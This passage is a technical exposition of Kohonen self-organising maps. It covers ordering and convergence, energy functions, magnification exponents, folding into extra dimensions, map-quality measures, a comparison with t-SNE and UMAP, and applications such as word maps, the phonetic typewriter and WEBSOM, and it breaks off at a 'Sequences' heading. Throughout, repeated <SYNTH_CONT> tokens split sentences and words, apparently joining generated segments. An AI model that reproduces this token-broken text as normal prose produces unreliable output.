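In practice, order in two dimensions looks very stable. Erwin and colleagues judged that a map is far more likely to move towards an ordered state, or stay in one, than to leave it. But this has been hard to prove. In simulations with inputs spread evenly over a square, a regular square net stays in place, yet Cottrell and colleagues noted that nobody had proved even this net stable. Villmann, Seiffert and Wismüller (2004), in *Theory and Applications of Neural Maps*, report that maps with short-range neighbourhoods can become unstable even if they start in order.

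The meaning of "ordered" is also unclear for a sheet whose inputs have dozens of dimensions, whereas a row has only two ordered arrangements. Fort and Pagès proposed that a map is organised if neighbouring units win adjacent regions of the input space. *A Bayesian Variational principle for dynamic Self Organizing Maps* (2022) proposed two other conditions. The response to an input should have one dominant peak on the sheet, which rules out a pinch, where one input excites several distant places. Near that peak, the distance between weight vectors should be proportional to the distance on the grid.

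Some partial results exist for more dimensions. Kohonen cited a 1992 proof by Helge Ritter, Thomas Martinetz and Klaus Schulten that a map can reach local order when its inputs come from a discrete set. But Hoshino (2011) still described the general properties of these maps as lacking mathematical proof, and *Kernel Center Adaptation in the Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Space Embedding Method* (2020) listed convergence in the general case among the open questions. Convergence would not guarantee global order, because a map can also settle into a tangled state.

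### Does the map minimise anything?

Many learning methods have an energy function, which assigns each state of the weights a number that training reduces on average. In a network trained by backpropagation, this number is the overall error. An energy function measures progress and rules out training that keeps cycling through the same states. In competitive learning without neighbours, the energy function is the quantisation error.

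For the SOM, the natural candidate adds up the errors of the winner's neighbours as well:

$$E = \sum_x \sum_j h_{cj}\,\lVert x - m_j \rVert^2$$

Here $c$ is the winner for input $x$. In 1989, Stephen Luttrell interpreted this function in a way that helps explain why maps become ordered. Suppose a sender transmits the number of the winning unit over a noisy channel, and a receiver uses the weight vector with that number as an approximation of the input. Noise changes $c$ into the number $j$ of a nearby unit with probability $h_{cj}$. Then $E$ is the total expected error. If neighbouring units have similar weight vectors, a mistake in the number adds little error, so an ordered map protects the message against noise.

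In the earlier example with the four inputs 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9, the map gives up some accuracy in return for much better protection against noise. K-means gave the disordered weights 0.15, 0.9 and 0.6, and the map gave 0.24, 0.48 and 0.80. Without noise, the mean squared error is about 0.001 for k-means and 0.011 for the map. If noise replaces a unit's number with a direct neighbour's one time in three at either end of the row, and half the time in the middle, the error rises to 0.14 for k-means but only to 0.05 for the map.

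Kohonen's rule nevertheless does not steadily reduce this function. It would if every input kept the same winner, but as the weight vectors move, the boundaries between the units' regions move too, and inputs near a boundary change winners. In the example, the input 0.36 lies halfway between the weights of units 1 and 2. It contributes 0.014 to $E$ if unit 1 wins but 0.059 if unit 2 wins, because unit 2's neighbourhood also includes unit 3, which is far from the input. Kohonen's rule does not account for these jumps. They do not occur in plain competitive learning, because only the winner's distance counts and the two units' distances are equal at the boundary.

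Erwin and colleagues proved that no other energy function works either. If one existed, a small change in one unit's weight would affect the average pull on a second unit exactly as much as the same change in the second would affect the pull on the first. They showed that this fails even for a row of units with evenly spread inputs, and that rescaling the pulls by a common factor does not help. They could only give each unit its own energy function. Since the units move together, a step that lowers one of these functions can raise another.

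With a finite set of inputs, the problem is less severe. Inputs rarely lie exactly on a boundary, so Kohonen's rule follows the slope of $E$ until some input changes its winner. Yet *Self Organizing Map algorithm and distortion measure* (2008) showed that the states where the map settles do not in general minimise $E$. Erwin and colleagues found that these states come very close to minimising it, but that $E$ describes training well only once the map is mostly in order. It therefore cannot explain how order arises from a random start.

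### Versions with an energy function

Heskes and Kappen (1993), in *Error potentials for self-organization*, repaired the problem by changing how the winner is chosen. In their version, the winner is the unit whose whole neighbourhood fits the input best:

$$c = \arg\min_i \sum_j h_{ij}\,\lVert x - m_j \rVert^2$$

The update stays the same. An input on a boundary now adds the same amount to $E$ whichever unit wins, so $E$ no longer jumps there and training lowers it on average. In the noisy-channel picture, the sender now allows for the noise when choosing which number to send. Heskes and Kappen proved that, for learning rules of this general type, an energy function exists only if the error that drives learning also selects the winner. Choosing the winner takes more computation, because each unit's score now includes its neighbours' distances.

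Training can get stuck in a disordered state even when the learning rule has an energy function. Heskes and Kappen studied three units in a row with evenly spread inputs. When the interaction between neighbours was weak, the energy $E$ had six minima. Two were ordered rows, and the other four were kinked rows in which training could get stuck. The kinked minima became shallower as the interaction grew stronger, and they vanished at a strength of about 0.082. Erwin and colleagues had similarly found that a sufficiently strong and wide interaction removes the disordered resting states under Kohonen's original rule.

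Christopher Bishop, Markus Svensén and Christopher Williams took a different approach in the late 1990s with the generative topographic map. It models each data point as the result of picking a grid point at random, mapping it into the data space with a smooth function, and adding noise. Training adjusts the function and the amount of noise to make the observed data as probable as possible. The standard algorithm never makes the data less probable from one pass to the next, and it needs no shrinking radius. But neighbouring grid points end up close together in the data space because the function is smooth, so the designer has built in the order that Kohonen wanted to explain.

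Ubukata, Notsu and Honda (2026), in *Self-Organizing Maps with Optimized Latent Positions*, gave each input its own position on the grid, which can lie between units. Their method shares each input $x$ among the units, and the cost of giving a share to unit $j$ is

$$\lVert x - m_j \rVert^2 + \gamma\,\lVert v - r_j \rVert^2$$

where $v$ is the input's position on the grid, $r_j$ is the unit's, and $\gamma$ sets how much the grid matters. The cost is low if the units sharing an input have similar weight vectors and lie close together on the grid. Training updates the positions, the weight vectors and the shares in turn. Each update finds the best values while the other two stay fixed, so the total objective, which also includes a term that keeps the shares soft, can never rise.

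Ubukata and colleagues compared five methods on 16 data sets, measuring how well neighbours in the data stayed neighbours on the map and vice versa. Their own method had the best average rank, 1.56, ahead of the generative topographic map at 2.31 and Kohonen's batch version at 3.38. The improvement over the batch version was statistically significant but often small. On images of handwritten digits, for example, the scores were 0.977 and 0.972. Kohonen's rule therefore seems to lose little in practice by lacking an energy function.

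The comparison also provides little evidence about how order arises, because every method started from the data's principal components, so the units were already in order before training. In preliminary tests of their own method, Ubukata and colleagues found that training was also stable when they assigned the inputs to units at random.

### How local is the rule?

How much a unit changes depends on its distance from the winning unit, so something has to carry this information across the sheet.

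Kohonen proposed that the winner emerges from interactions between cells, through short-range excitation and longer-range inhibition. In his 1982 simulation, a row of 50 cells received a smooth hump of excitation. When the feedback between cells was weak, their activity followed the hump. When the feedback exceeded a critical strength, the activity broke up into sharp clusters about as wide as the range of excitation. Purely local connections can therefore produce clear winners, but they can also produce several at once, which is how a pinch begins.

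To save computing time, Kohonen replaced part of this competition with the sheet-wide threshold in his successful simulation of a physically plausible sheet. He reported "varying degrees of success" with more detailed models.

The wide starting radius poses a second problem. The one-dimensional proof shows that interaction between direct neighbours is enough to produce order eventually, but the work on metastable states shows that ordering can take orders of magnitude longer when the range is short. Fast and reliable ordering therefore depends on interactions that are not very local at first. The user also sets the schedule on which the radius and the learning rate shrink, and this schedule could not be derived from the signals that any one unit receives.

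The versions with an energy function are no more local than the original map. In Heskes and Kappen's version, each unit needs information about how well its neighbours match the input before the units compete. In Ubukata and colleagues' version, each unit's share in an input depends on the costs of all the other units.

By 2013 Kohonen had concluded that attempts to build the neighbourhood function from nerve cells alone "have not been successful". He thought a diffusing chemical would work better as the control signal. Highly active cells would release it, and its concentration would fall with distance from them. The concentration at each connection would determine how much it could change. Each connection would then respond only to its immediate surroundings, even though the chemical could spread over a wide area. Kohonen reported that a model of his from 2005 and 2006, with this kind of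 diffusion, could achieve global order.

Such a chemical could serve as the neighbourhood function, but the cells would still need a way to settle on a single centre of activity. The chemical's spread would also have to shrink as the map matured, unless the sheet had another way to move from coarse ordering to fine tuning.

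## What does a trained map keep, distort and leave out?

The neighbourhood function affects both the order of a map and how accurately its weight vectors represent the inputs. If the radius is too wide, a feature of the data can disappear from the map.

### A map without neighbours

Luttrell's sender compresses the data by transmitting only the number of the winning unit. On a map of 256 units, this number takes eight bits, however long the input was. If the channel has no noise, the scheme is ordinary vector quantisation, and engineers call its list of weight vectors a codebook.

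In 1980 Linde, Buzo and Gray published a standard way to build a codebook, which repeatedly moves each vector towards the average of the inputs closest to it. The version that takes one random input at a time moves only the winner. Ritter, Martinetz and Schulten (1992) pointed out in *Neural Computation and Self-Organizing Maps* that this version is Kohonen's rule with a neighbourhood function of zero for every unit except the winner. It is also k-means applied to one input at a time. Each weight vector settles at the average of the inputs that its unit wins. With a neighbourhood, the average also includes inputs that nearby units win, which is why the ordered map in the earlier example fitted its four inputs less closely than k-means did.

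Different methods can also trade accuracy for order. Ubukata and colleagues mapped 500 points from a saddle-shaped surface. Of the four methods they compared, their own kept neighbours together best but had the largest quantisation error, 0.0102. An older method, soft topographic vector quantisation, had the smallest, 0.0057. But on images of handwritten digits, their method had the smallest error of the four and the best score on one of the two measures of order. So although widening the radius on a given map reduces accuracy, a better method can sometimes improve both accuracy and order.

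If the radius shrinks enough, a SOM and k-means should give nearly the same result. *A Comparative Analysis of Clustering Algorithms for Characterizing Surface Ocean Variability* (Rodríguez-Méndez, Ser-Giacomi and colleagues, 2026) applied both to 12,996 daily images of sea temperature off eastern Spain. K-means with four groups and a SOM with a two-by-two grid both found four clusters that matched the seasons. This agreement is expected, because the SOM's radius shrank from one grid step to a third of a step, which is below Kohonen's recommended minimum. At that final radius, a direct neighbour learns at only about 1% of the winner's rate.

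### A curved sheet through the data

Principal component analysis (PCA), the source of Kohonen's ordered starting weights, finds the flat sheet with the smallest mean squared distance to the data. It works well if the data are roughly flat, but no straight line can follow data that lie along an arc.

In 1989 Trevor Hastie and Werner Stuetzle defined the principal curve, a curved alternative to the straight principal components of PCA. It runs through the middle of the data, and each point on it is the average of all the data that are closer to that point than to any other on the curve. A principal surface does the same with a sheet. If a principal curve is straight, it lies along one of the principal components.

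A SOM approximates such a surface with a finite number of points. Each unit's weight vector is one of these points, and the unit wins the inputs closest to it. The averaging condition holds exactly only if the winner learns alone, but the chapter *Mathematical Analysis of Kohonen's Model* in Ritter and colleagues' book explains why some neighbourhood helps. Real data are a finite sample, and without smoothing the surface bends to touch every data point. The neighbourhood smooths the surface by averaging over a wider region, which works best when that region contains enough data points.

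Ritter and colleagues also used the lack of smoothing. To find a short route through a set of cities (the travelling salesman problem), they let a one-dimensional chain of units bend until it touched every city. A very long row of units trained on points from a square similarly winds back and forth until it fills the square.

Ubukata and colleagues compared PCA with the curved methods on 16 data sets, and the curved methods mostly did better. Kohonen's batch version scored higher than PCA on 15 of the 16, for example by 0.922 to 0.835 (out of 1) on heart disease records with 13 variables. The exception was a set of iris flower measurements with only four variables, where PCA scored slightly higher. The comparison somewhat favours the curved methods, because each was tuned over 100 attempts to maximise this score, and PCA has no settings to tune.

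### Frequent inputs get more units

A trained map gives more space to inputs that occur often. Kohonen tested this in 1982 by drawing inputs from an area and varying the share that came from one half. Once the map had settled, that half's share of the map roughly equalled its share of the inputs, and he concluded that the map used its units "optimally in accordance with need".

Researchers call this effect magnification. Later analysis of a single row of units found that the density of units increases less than proportionally with the density of inputs. Under Kohonen's rule, where the inputs have density $p$, the density of units is proportional to $p^{2/3}$, a result that *Winner-Relaxing Self-Organizing Maps* attributes to a 1986 paper by Ritter and Schulten.

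The exponent follows from a short calculation, which *Magnification Control in Self-Organizing Maps and Neural Gas* carries out for a wider family of rules. Let $w(r)$ be the weight of the unit at position $r$ in a long row. When the row has settled, the pulls on that unit cancel:

$$\int h(u)\,[w(r+u) - w(r)]\;p(w(r+u))\;w'(r+u)\,du = 0$$

Here $u$ is the distance along the row from the unit to the winner. The derivative $w'$ is the gap between the weights of adjacent units, so it converts steps along the row into ranges of input. If the density and the gaps change slowly, each factor is close to its value at $r$ plus a small correction. The neighbourhood function is the same on both sides, so the largest terms cancel, and the next largest give

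$$p'\,(w')^3 + \tfrac{3}{2}\,p\,w'\,w'' = 0$$

The first term is the extra pull from the side where inputs are more frequent. The second comes from the uneven spacing of the units. The two must balance, which gives $w' \propto p^{-2/3}$. Smaller gaps mean more units, so the density of units is proportional to $p^{2/3}$.

Without neighbours, the exponent is 1/3. Ritter and colleagues also give a formula for the cases in between. If the winner and $n$ units on each side all learn equally, the row settles as if it were minimising the average of the error raised to the power

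$$q = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{3}{2(2n+1)^2}$$

and the density of units is then proportional to $p^{1/(1+q)}$. With $n = 0$, $q$ is 2, the ordinary squared error. A squared error makes large errors very costly, so it keeps many units in regions with few inputs, where the gaps would otherwise grow wide. As $n$ increases, $q$ falls towards 1/2, large errors count for less, and more units move to the busy regions.

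Suppose a row of 90 units receives inputs between 0 and 1, and an input is eight times as likely to fall in the upper half as in the lower half. Ignoring effects at the borders, the units divide as follows:

| Which units learn | Exponent | Units in the busy half | Units in the quiet half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner only | 1/3 | 60 | 30 |
| Winner and one neighbour on each side | 3/5 | 70 | 20 |
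| Wide neighbourhood | 2/3 | 72 | 18 |
| Proportional allocation, for comparison | 1 | 80 | 10 |

The less frequently sampled half of the input range supplies a ninth of the inputs, but with a wide neighbourhood it takes up a fifth of the row of units. The size of a region on a finished map therefore measures neither how common its inputs are nor how much they vary.

With an exponent of 1, every unit would win equally often, and knowing which unit won would give as much information as possible. Kohonen's map falls short of this optimum, which he described. However, Villmann and colleagues note that the law holds only in one dimension. On a sheet, according to *Magnification Laws of Winner-Relaxing and Winner-Enhancing Kohonen Feature Maps*, the density of units generally depends on neighbouring regions too. Kohonen's experiment used inputs from a two-dimensional area, so the law does not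 directly contradict it. Villmann and colleagues also describe ways to change the exponent, such as giving units their own learning rates. Changing it can help users find rare features in satellite images.

### When the data have more dimensions than the grid

A flat grid has two dimensions, and most data have more. Ritter and colleagues analysed a simple case in which inputs are spread evenly through a box. The box's length and width match those of the grid, with one unit of length per grid step, and its height runs from $-s$ to $s$.

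In a low box, the sheet of weight vectors lies flat at half height, so its units differ only in length and width. The winning unit therefore depends only on the input's length and width, and the map contains no information about height.

A taller box makes the flat sheet unstable. If a small wave appears in the sheet, a unit on a crest sits slightly above its neighbours, which tilts the boundaries of its region outwards at the top. The unit then wins more of the high inputs and fewer of the low ones, so the average of the inputs it wins rises and the wave grows. This effect is stronger in a taller box. The neighbourhood counteracts it by averaging each unit with units farther along the wave.

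For a wide Gaussian neighbourhood of radius $\sigma$, the force that flattens a wave is proportional to

$$1 - \frac{s^2k^2}{3}\,e^{-k^2\sigma^2/2}$$

where $k$ is $2\pi$ divided by the wavelength. The sheet stays flat as long as this is positive for every wave. Long waves barely curve the sheet, so $k^2$ is small and they die out. Short waves die out too, because the neighbourhood averages over crests and troughs together, which makes the exponential tiny. The most dangerous wave lies in between, at $k^2 = 2/\sigma^2$. Inserting this value gives the greatest half-height at which the sheet stays flat, and the wavelength of the first folds:

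$$s^* = \sigma\sqrt{3e/2} \approx 2.02\,\sigma, \qquad \lambda^* = \pi\sqrt{2}\,\sigma \approx 4.44\,\sigma$$

With a radius of 3, the limit is about 6.1, so the sheet stays flat in a box with a half-height of 5. It folds in a box with a half-height of 7, forming waves roughly 13 grid steps long.

Ritter and colleagues show the change in two simulations with a 40 × 40 grid. In a box measuring 40 × 40 × 10, the sheet stayed flat apart from shallow bumps. In a box measuring 40 × 40 × 14, it folded up and down to cover the height as well. The theory predicts both results for any radius between about 2.5 and 3.5.

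They tested the formula more closely on a chain of 128 units in a flat strip. With a radius of 5, the predicted limit was about 10.1. When the strip's half-height was 9.9, just below the limit, waves of about the predicted length were already prominent, though the chain was still straight on average. A separate calculation for a sheet in which only the winner and its four nearest neighbours learn gave a limit of 1.55 grid steps, and simulations agreed with that too.

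When the sheet folds, height varies from place to place on the map. In a run with a radius of 1.4 and a half-height of 4, shading the units by height produced irregular stripes, which Ritter and colleagues compared to those in the visual cortex. The map lays out the two features that vary most, a behaviour Kohonen had called the automatic choice of feature dimensions. A weaker feature does not show on the map until its standard deviation passes a threshold set by the radius. For an evenly spread feature, that threshold is about 1.17 times the radius.

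For very large grids, Kohonen suggested a final radius of about 5% of the grid's shorter side. By Ritter and colleagues' formula, a third feature then stays hidden if its range is less than about a fifth of the range of the feature mapped along that side. A smaller final radius reveals weaker features, but the folds that reveal them also separate inputs that differ only slightly in those features.

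A map can miss many weak features that together hold much of the variance. In this analysis, each extra dimension affects the sheet independently, so all of these features can stay below the threshold. With a radius of 3 and a box 40 units long and wide, 32 extra features with a half-height of 5 would together hold half of the total variance, and the map would show none of them. A feature with low variance can still be important, since a small but consistent difference may separate two diseases. Multiplying a feature by a constant can bring it above the threshold, so what the map shows depends on the user's choice of distance measure.

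### How to measure the quality of a map

The quantisation error does not depend on the grid, so shuffling the units leaves it unchanged. Researchers have therefore proposed many measures of order, and *A Survey and Implementation of Performance Metrics for Self-Organized Maps* (Forest, Azzag and colleagues, 2020) presents a software library of the main ones.

The topographic error is the fraction of inputs whose two best-matching units are not adjacent on the grid. In the four-input example, the k-means weights of 0.15, 0.9 and 0.6 give an error of 50%, because the two best-matching units for inputs 0.1 and 0.2 are at opposite ends of the row. The ordered map has an error of zero.

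A map can have a low topographic error and still fit the data poorly. The flat sheet in the box has an error of zero even when it does not represent height at all. For this reason, *SOM-CPC* (2022), a paper on maps of time series, recommends using the measure only alongside others that assess how well the units group the data. Forest and colleagues describe a combined error that penalises both a poor fit and a tangled grid. It adds the squared distance between an input and its winner to the length of the shortest path from the winner through neighbouring units to the second-best unit, measured as the sum of squared distances between successive weight vectors.

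The topographic product checks whether the grid has a suitable number of dimensions. For each unit, it ranks the other units by distance on the grid and by distance between weight vectors. It then compares the $k$th neighbour in one ranking with the $k$th in the other, using two ratios:

$$Q_1 = \frac{\text{weight distance to the } k\text{th grid neighbour}}{\text{weight distance to the } k\text{th weight neighbour}}$$

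$$Q_2 = \frac{\text{grid distance to the } k\text{th grid neighbour}}{\text{grid distance to the } k\text{th weight neighbour}}$$

The first ratio is at least 1 and the second is at most 1. The measure multiplies them over growing neighbourhoods and averages the logarithm of the result over all units. A value near zero suggests that the grid fits, a negative value that it has too few dimensions, and a positive value that it has too many.

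Villmann and colleagues thought that this product and its variants seemed to be the best tools available, but it uses only the weight vectors, not the data, so it cannot distinguish a fold in the map from a curve in the data. If the inputs form a horseshoe, a single row of units can follow it perfectly, but the product falls below zero because the two ends are close together in the data and far apart on the grid. The flat sheet in the box causes the opposite error. Its weight vectors form a regular square net, so the product is close to zero despite the missing height.

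Trustworthiness does use the data. It looks for false neighbours, meaning inputs that are close together on the map but not in the data. *ibUMAP* (2026), a paper on one of the newer mapping methods, uses the standard scaling for $n$ inputs and $k$ neighbours each:

$$T = 1 - \frac{2}{nk(2n-3k-1)} \sum_i \sum_{j \in U_i} \big(r(i,j) - k\big)$$

Here $U_i$ contains the false neighbours of input $i$, and $r(i,j)$ is the rank of input $j$ when the other inputs are sorted by distance from $i$ in the data. A score of 1 means there are no false neighbours. A companion measure, continuity, falls when the map separates true neighbours. In the box, trustworthiness would fall because inputs at very different heights share a winner.

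Both scores depend on $k$, and with a small $k$ they don't measure the map's overall layout. SOMs also produce ties, because all inputs with the same winner are at distance zero from each other on the grid. With Kohonen's rule of thumb of 50 inputs per unit, an input has about 49 equally close neighbours, so if $k$ is 5, the program needs a rule for handling the ties. Forest and colleagues include all the tied inputs and reduce their weight, but other programs may do it differently. When a SOM is compared with a method that gives every input its own position, the difference in scores may partly reflect this choice.

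None of these measures shows whether slightly different data would produce the same map. *Statistical tools to assess the reliability of self-organizing maps* proposes training many maps on random resamples of the data and counting how often two particular inputs land on the same or touching units. On a 10 × 10 grid whose units all win equally often, two unrelated inputs would do this about 8% of the time. If a pair does it much more often, the two inputs are probably similar.

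### Comparison with t-SNE and UMAP

Since about 2010, many researchers have visualised high-dimensional data with t-SNE, which Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton introduced in 2008, or UMAP, which followed in 2018. Both methods give each data point its own position in the plane, without a grid or weight vectors, and move the points until neighbours in the data are neighbours in the picture.

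*χ-SOM* (Kaminski and Koch, 2026) explains how t-SNE and UMAP work. T-SNE places a bell curve around every data point and adjusts its width so that each point has roughly the same effective number of neighbours. It turns the distances between points into probabilities, does the same in the plane with a heavier-tailed curve, and moves the points in the plane to make the two sets of probabilities match. UMAP builds a network that links each point to its nearest neighbours, then pulls linked points together in the plane and pushes randomly chosen unlinked points apart.

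t-SNE and UMAP are both good at keeping neighbours together. In a comparison on eight data sets in *NCP* (2026), t-SNE had an average neighbourhood score of 0.392 and UMAP 0.351, both much better than the other three methods tested. t-SNE was ahead on seven of the eight data sets. *AKRMap* (2025) reports trustworthiness for a large set of vectors that a neural network computed from images and text. With 20 neighbours, t-SNE scored 0.89, UMAP 0.86 and PCA 0.72. Kaminski and Koch accept that a standard SOM may not keep neighbours together as well as t-SNE and UMAP do.

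The newer methods, t-SNE and UMAP, separate clusters well but preserve the distances between points poorly, as Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026) showed in *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*. A wide gap between two clusters in the picture therefore does not show that they are very different. A SOM's grid does not preserve distances either, but a U-matrix can display them. Kaminski and Koch used a U-matrix in mapping 1.7 million chemical compounds on 5.1 million units, about five times as many units as in Amos's map. With three units per compound, the map has spare units between clusters, which the U-matrix shows as ridges.

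A projection can score well and still be unstable. *A Perturbation-Driven Framework for Sensitivity Analysis of Dimensionality Reduction* (2026) found that t-SNE generally had higher trustworthiness and continuity than UMAP, but that small changes to some data sets sharply lowered t-SNE's scores. Across random resamples of the data, UMAP's distances varied much more than t-SNE's, although their average trustworthiness was similar. A stable picture can also show a pattern that isn't real. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) describes data sets on which repeated runs produced nearly identical pictures of noise.

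Some of this loss is unavoidable because the SOM draws data in a fixed, small number of dimensions. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) cites theoretical work showing that any method that does this must misrepresent neighbourhoods for almost all possible data sets.

People still choose SOMs partly because a trained map can be applied to new data. Liu, Ma and Zhong (2024), in *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, traced much of the misuse of t-SNE and UMAP to the lack of a map defined independently of the data points. In a SOM, the weight vectors define such a map, and a new input goes to its winner. *A useful representation of TESS light curves* (2026) gives this as a reason for using a SOM to sort stellar brightness records from a planet-hunting satellite. PCA first reduced each record to 200 numbers. Without that step, or with too few components,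 the map was less well organised.

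## What have self-organising maps been able to do?

Kohonen proposed in 1982 that maps could order high-level features as well as tones, and so help explain how the brain handles meaning. Over the next two decades, he and others built maps of words, speech sounds and documents, and used maps inside systems that read stories or moved robot arms. In most of these systems, the map only put similar inputs close together. People chose the input features, and other components, several of which learned from labels or errors, did the remaining work.

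### Maps of words

Letters make poor inputs for a map of meanings, since "cat" is closer in spelling to "car" than to "tiger". Ritter and Kohonen (1989), in *Self-Organizing Semantic Maps*, therefore described each word by its context. In their first simulation, the words were 16 animal names, and the context was a list of 13 yes-or-no attributes covering size (small, medium, big), body (two legs, four legs, hair, hooves, mane, feathers) and habits (hunts, runs, flies, swims).

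Each input had two parts, a code for the animal's name and the list of attributes. The name code had 16 numbers, all zero except the one that marked the animal. Ritter and Kohonen set this number to only 0.2, so that the attributes would determine which animals were close together. A horse and a cow differ in two attributes, and a horse and a dove in ten. Before any rescaling, the squared distances are therefore 2.08 and 10.08, of which the names contribute 0.08.

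After training, Ritter and Kohonen presented the names alone, with all the attributes set to zero. The best-matching units for the names still formed sensible groups, with birds in one region and mammals in another, and hunters separate from grazers among the mammals. Choe's lecture slides on the same example, *Haykin Chapter 9* (2012), label every unit with the animal it responds to most strongly, and these labels divide the whole grid into coherent categories.

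The similarities were already in the table of attributes, which people had written. The map arranged them on a flat grid and linked each name to its place there, so that the name alone could later select the right region.

The second simulation used no attributes. A program generated three-word sentences such as "Mary likes meat" and "Jim speaks well" from a vocabulary of 30 words. Each word $v$ received a random vector $r_v$ as its code, so the codes carried no information about meaning or grammar. The context of a word $w$ was the average code of the words just before it, followed by the average code of the words just after it:

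$$c_w = \Big[\sum_v P(v \text{ before } w)\,r_v,\;\; \sum_v P(v \text{ after } w)\,r_v\Big]$$

The input for each word combined the word's context with a scaled-down copy of its own code. On the finished map, nouns, verbs and adverbs occupied separate regions, and words with related meanings tended to lie close together within them.

The separation follows from the formula. "Runs" and "walks" follow the same nouns and precede the same adverbs, so the probabilities in their sums, and therefore their context vectors, are almost equal. "Mary" and "Jim" can also replace each other in most sentences, but they occur in different positions from the verbs. Words that can replace each other therefore end up close together on the map, regardless of their random codes.

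This is better evidence of self-organisation than the animal map, because the input didn't label which words were nouns. However, the sentences came from templates that specified which kinds of word could go where, so word positions followed the categories much more consistently than they do in ordinary speech.

Later maps used real text. *Learning to Understand* describes one that was trained on an English translation of the Grimm fairy tales and covered the 150 most common words. The verbs formed their own area at the top of the map. Kohonen (2010) made similar maps of Chinese words and found that a word's position seemed to reflect its role in the sentence as well as its word class.

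A map of this kind shows which words are used in similar ways, but it cannot interpret or produce a sentence. It also averages all of a word's contexts, so an ambiguous word such as "bank" gets a single position for all its meanings. Modern language models also learn about words from the surrounding text, but they use backpropagation and can represent a word differently in each sentence.

### The phonetic typewriter

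Speech suits a SOM better than raw photographs do, because a speaker's "a" has a similar mix of frequencies each time. *Microprocessor Implementation of a Large Vocabulary Speech Recognizer and Phonetic Typewriter* (Kohonen, Torkkola and colleagues, 1987) described a system that typed Finnish or Japanese as a person spoke. It ran on an IBM personal computer with two extra processor boards.

About a hundred times a second, the system reduced the sound to 15 numbers for its strength at different frequencies. It then found the best-matching unit on a map whose units were labelled with phonemes, the basic sounds of a language. This produced a long string of labels. The system recorded a phoneme when enough labels within a short stretch agreed, and each phoneme had its own threshold.

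Brief consonants such as "k", "p" and "t" were harder to recognise because they change quickly and their steady parts sound alike. Kohonen and colleagues trained extra maps only on the transitions between sounds. These maps distinguished the consonants with about 90% accuracy and improved the whole system's accuracy by six to seven per cent.

After the main map had self-organised, a supervised method called learning vector quantisation refined its weight vectors using correctly labelled speech. In its basic form, the method moves the winner towards an input if the winner's label is right and away from it if the label is wrong. The system needed 100 sample words from each new speaker and took 25 minutes to adapt.

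The tuned system got 75% to 90% of phonemes right, depending on the speaker and the vocabulary. A separate program then corrected the spelling. Many errors were systematic. For example, the Finnish word "hauki" (pike) nearly always came out as "haouki". The program compared the transcriptions with the correct spellings and derived a rule for each error, adding surrounding letters only when the rule conflicted with an earlier one. From 5,000 spoken words it derived about 11,000 rules, which could correct up to 70% of the errors.

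After correction, 90% to 97% of letters were right. The upper figure is as expected, since removing 70% of a 10% error rate leaves 3%. In another mode, the system chose the closest word from a list of 1,000 and was right 96% to 98% of the time.

The choice of languages helped a great deal, because Finnish and romanised Japanese are spelled almost exactly as they sound, so a string of phonemes is nearly a finished text. English would have required much more knowledge of individual words. According to a 1988 article on the system, *The "neural" phonetic typewriter*, the system could not be compared directly with conventional ones that recognised whole words, because its vocabulary was unlimited. The 1987 paper does not report how accurate the map was before supervised tuning, so we cannot tell from its figures how much of the accuracy came from self-organisation and how much from the labels.

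### Maps of document collections

In the 1990s Kohonen's group applied self-organising maps to large collections of text. Their system, WEBSOM, placed documents with similar vocabularies close together so that a reader could browse a collection like a map. It represented each document as a list of word counts, ignoring word order. Kohonen argued that analysing the meaning of the texts would have been more accurate but was impractical for collections of this size.

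A small test used 4,000 news articles from Reuters, 1,000 in each of four categories, and a map of 2,000 units. The program did not use the categories in training, yet articles from the same category mostly landed together. Three of the four categories each formed a single connected area.

The map of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* was much larger. The group split the longest articles into sections, which gave 115,000 documents averaging 490 words. They removed the formatting, reduced words to their basic forms and gave little weight to words that occurred in a large share of the documents. This left a vocabulary of 39,058 words. Each document therefore needed one number per word in the vocabulary, which was too many for the computers of the time.

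They shortened these lists by random projection. They gave each word a fixed vector of 1,000 random numbers, scaled to length one, and represented each document as the weighted sum of its words' vectors. In 1,000 dimensions, two random vectors are almost at right angles, with a typical dot product of about 0.03. Different words therefore interfere very little with each other, and the distances between documents stay roughly the same. Ritter and Kohonen had used random word codes similarly in 1989.

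The finished map had 12,096 units. A user who clicked the unit labelled "shark" got a list of articles on sharks. Nearby units held articles on birds, insects and larvae. Articles on whales and dolphins were farther away, followed by those on whaling and harpoons. Kohonen took this as proof that topics change smoothly across the map.

The group's largest map covered 6,840,568 patent abstracts from the United States, Europe and Japan. They used a vocabulary of 43,222 words and reduced each abstract to 500 numbers. The map had 1,002,240 units, and each number in a weight vector took one byte, so the weights alone filled about 500 megabytes. Training took six weeks, even with many shortcuts. A search took a few seconds. For the query "laser surgery on the cornea", the program marked the 20 best-matching units, which lay close together.

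Human classification influenced the patent map through the word weights, although the training itself used no labels. Kohonen, Kaski and colleagues (2000), in *Self organization of a massive document collection*, gave a word more weight if it occurred mainly in a few of the existing patent classes, because such a word is a better indicator of a document's topic than one spread evenly across them.

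The first version of WEBSOM had relied more on self-organisation. It used two maps. The first grouped words by their neighbours in the text, as Ritter and Kohonen had done. The program then counted how many of a document's words fell into each group, and the second map arranged the documents by those counts. Kohonen's team eventually replaced the word map with random projection. Kohonen explained that the word map's result was not uniquely defined and that random projection was orders of magnitude more effective computationally. Kohonen and colleagues added that random projection classified documents more accurately and avoided a "more or less haphazard" grouping of words.

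This is awkward for the larger claim about self-organisation, because the word map was the part of the system that had learned something like meaning, and fixed random numbers worked better. One explanation is that grouping words discards detail. If "cornea" and "retina" fall on the same unit, the document map can no longer distinguish them, whereas random projection keeps them almost completely separate. The result shows only that this way of learning word meanings did not help here; word meanings could still be useful for search.

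It is also unclear how well the patent map worked as a search tool. Kohonen and colleagues spent two years on the software and had no time to build other search methods at the same scale for comparison. They also did not run a standard retrieval test, with fixed queries and known relevant documents.

Assigning each document to a single unit loses information about texts that cover several topics. Kohonen later suggested approximating a document by a weighted sum of several units' weight vectors, with non-negative coefficients. In his experiments on large collections, this usually took less than one per cent of the units. If the units have class labels, adding up the coefficients for each label shows how far the document belongs to each class.

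### Sequences

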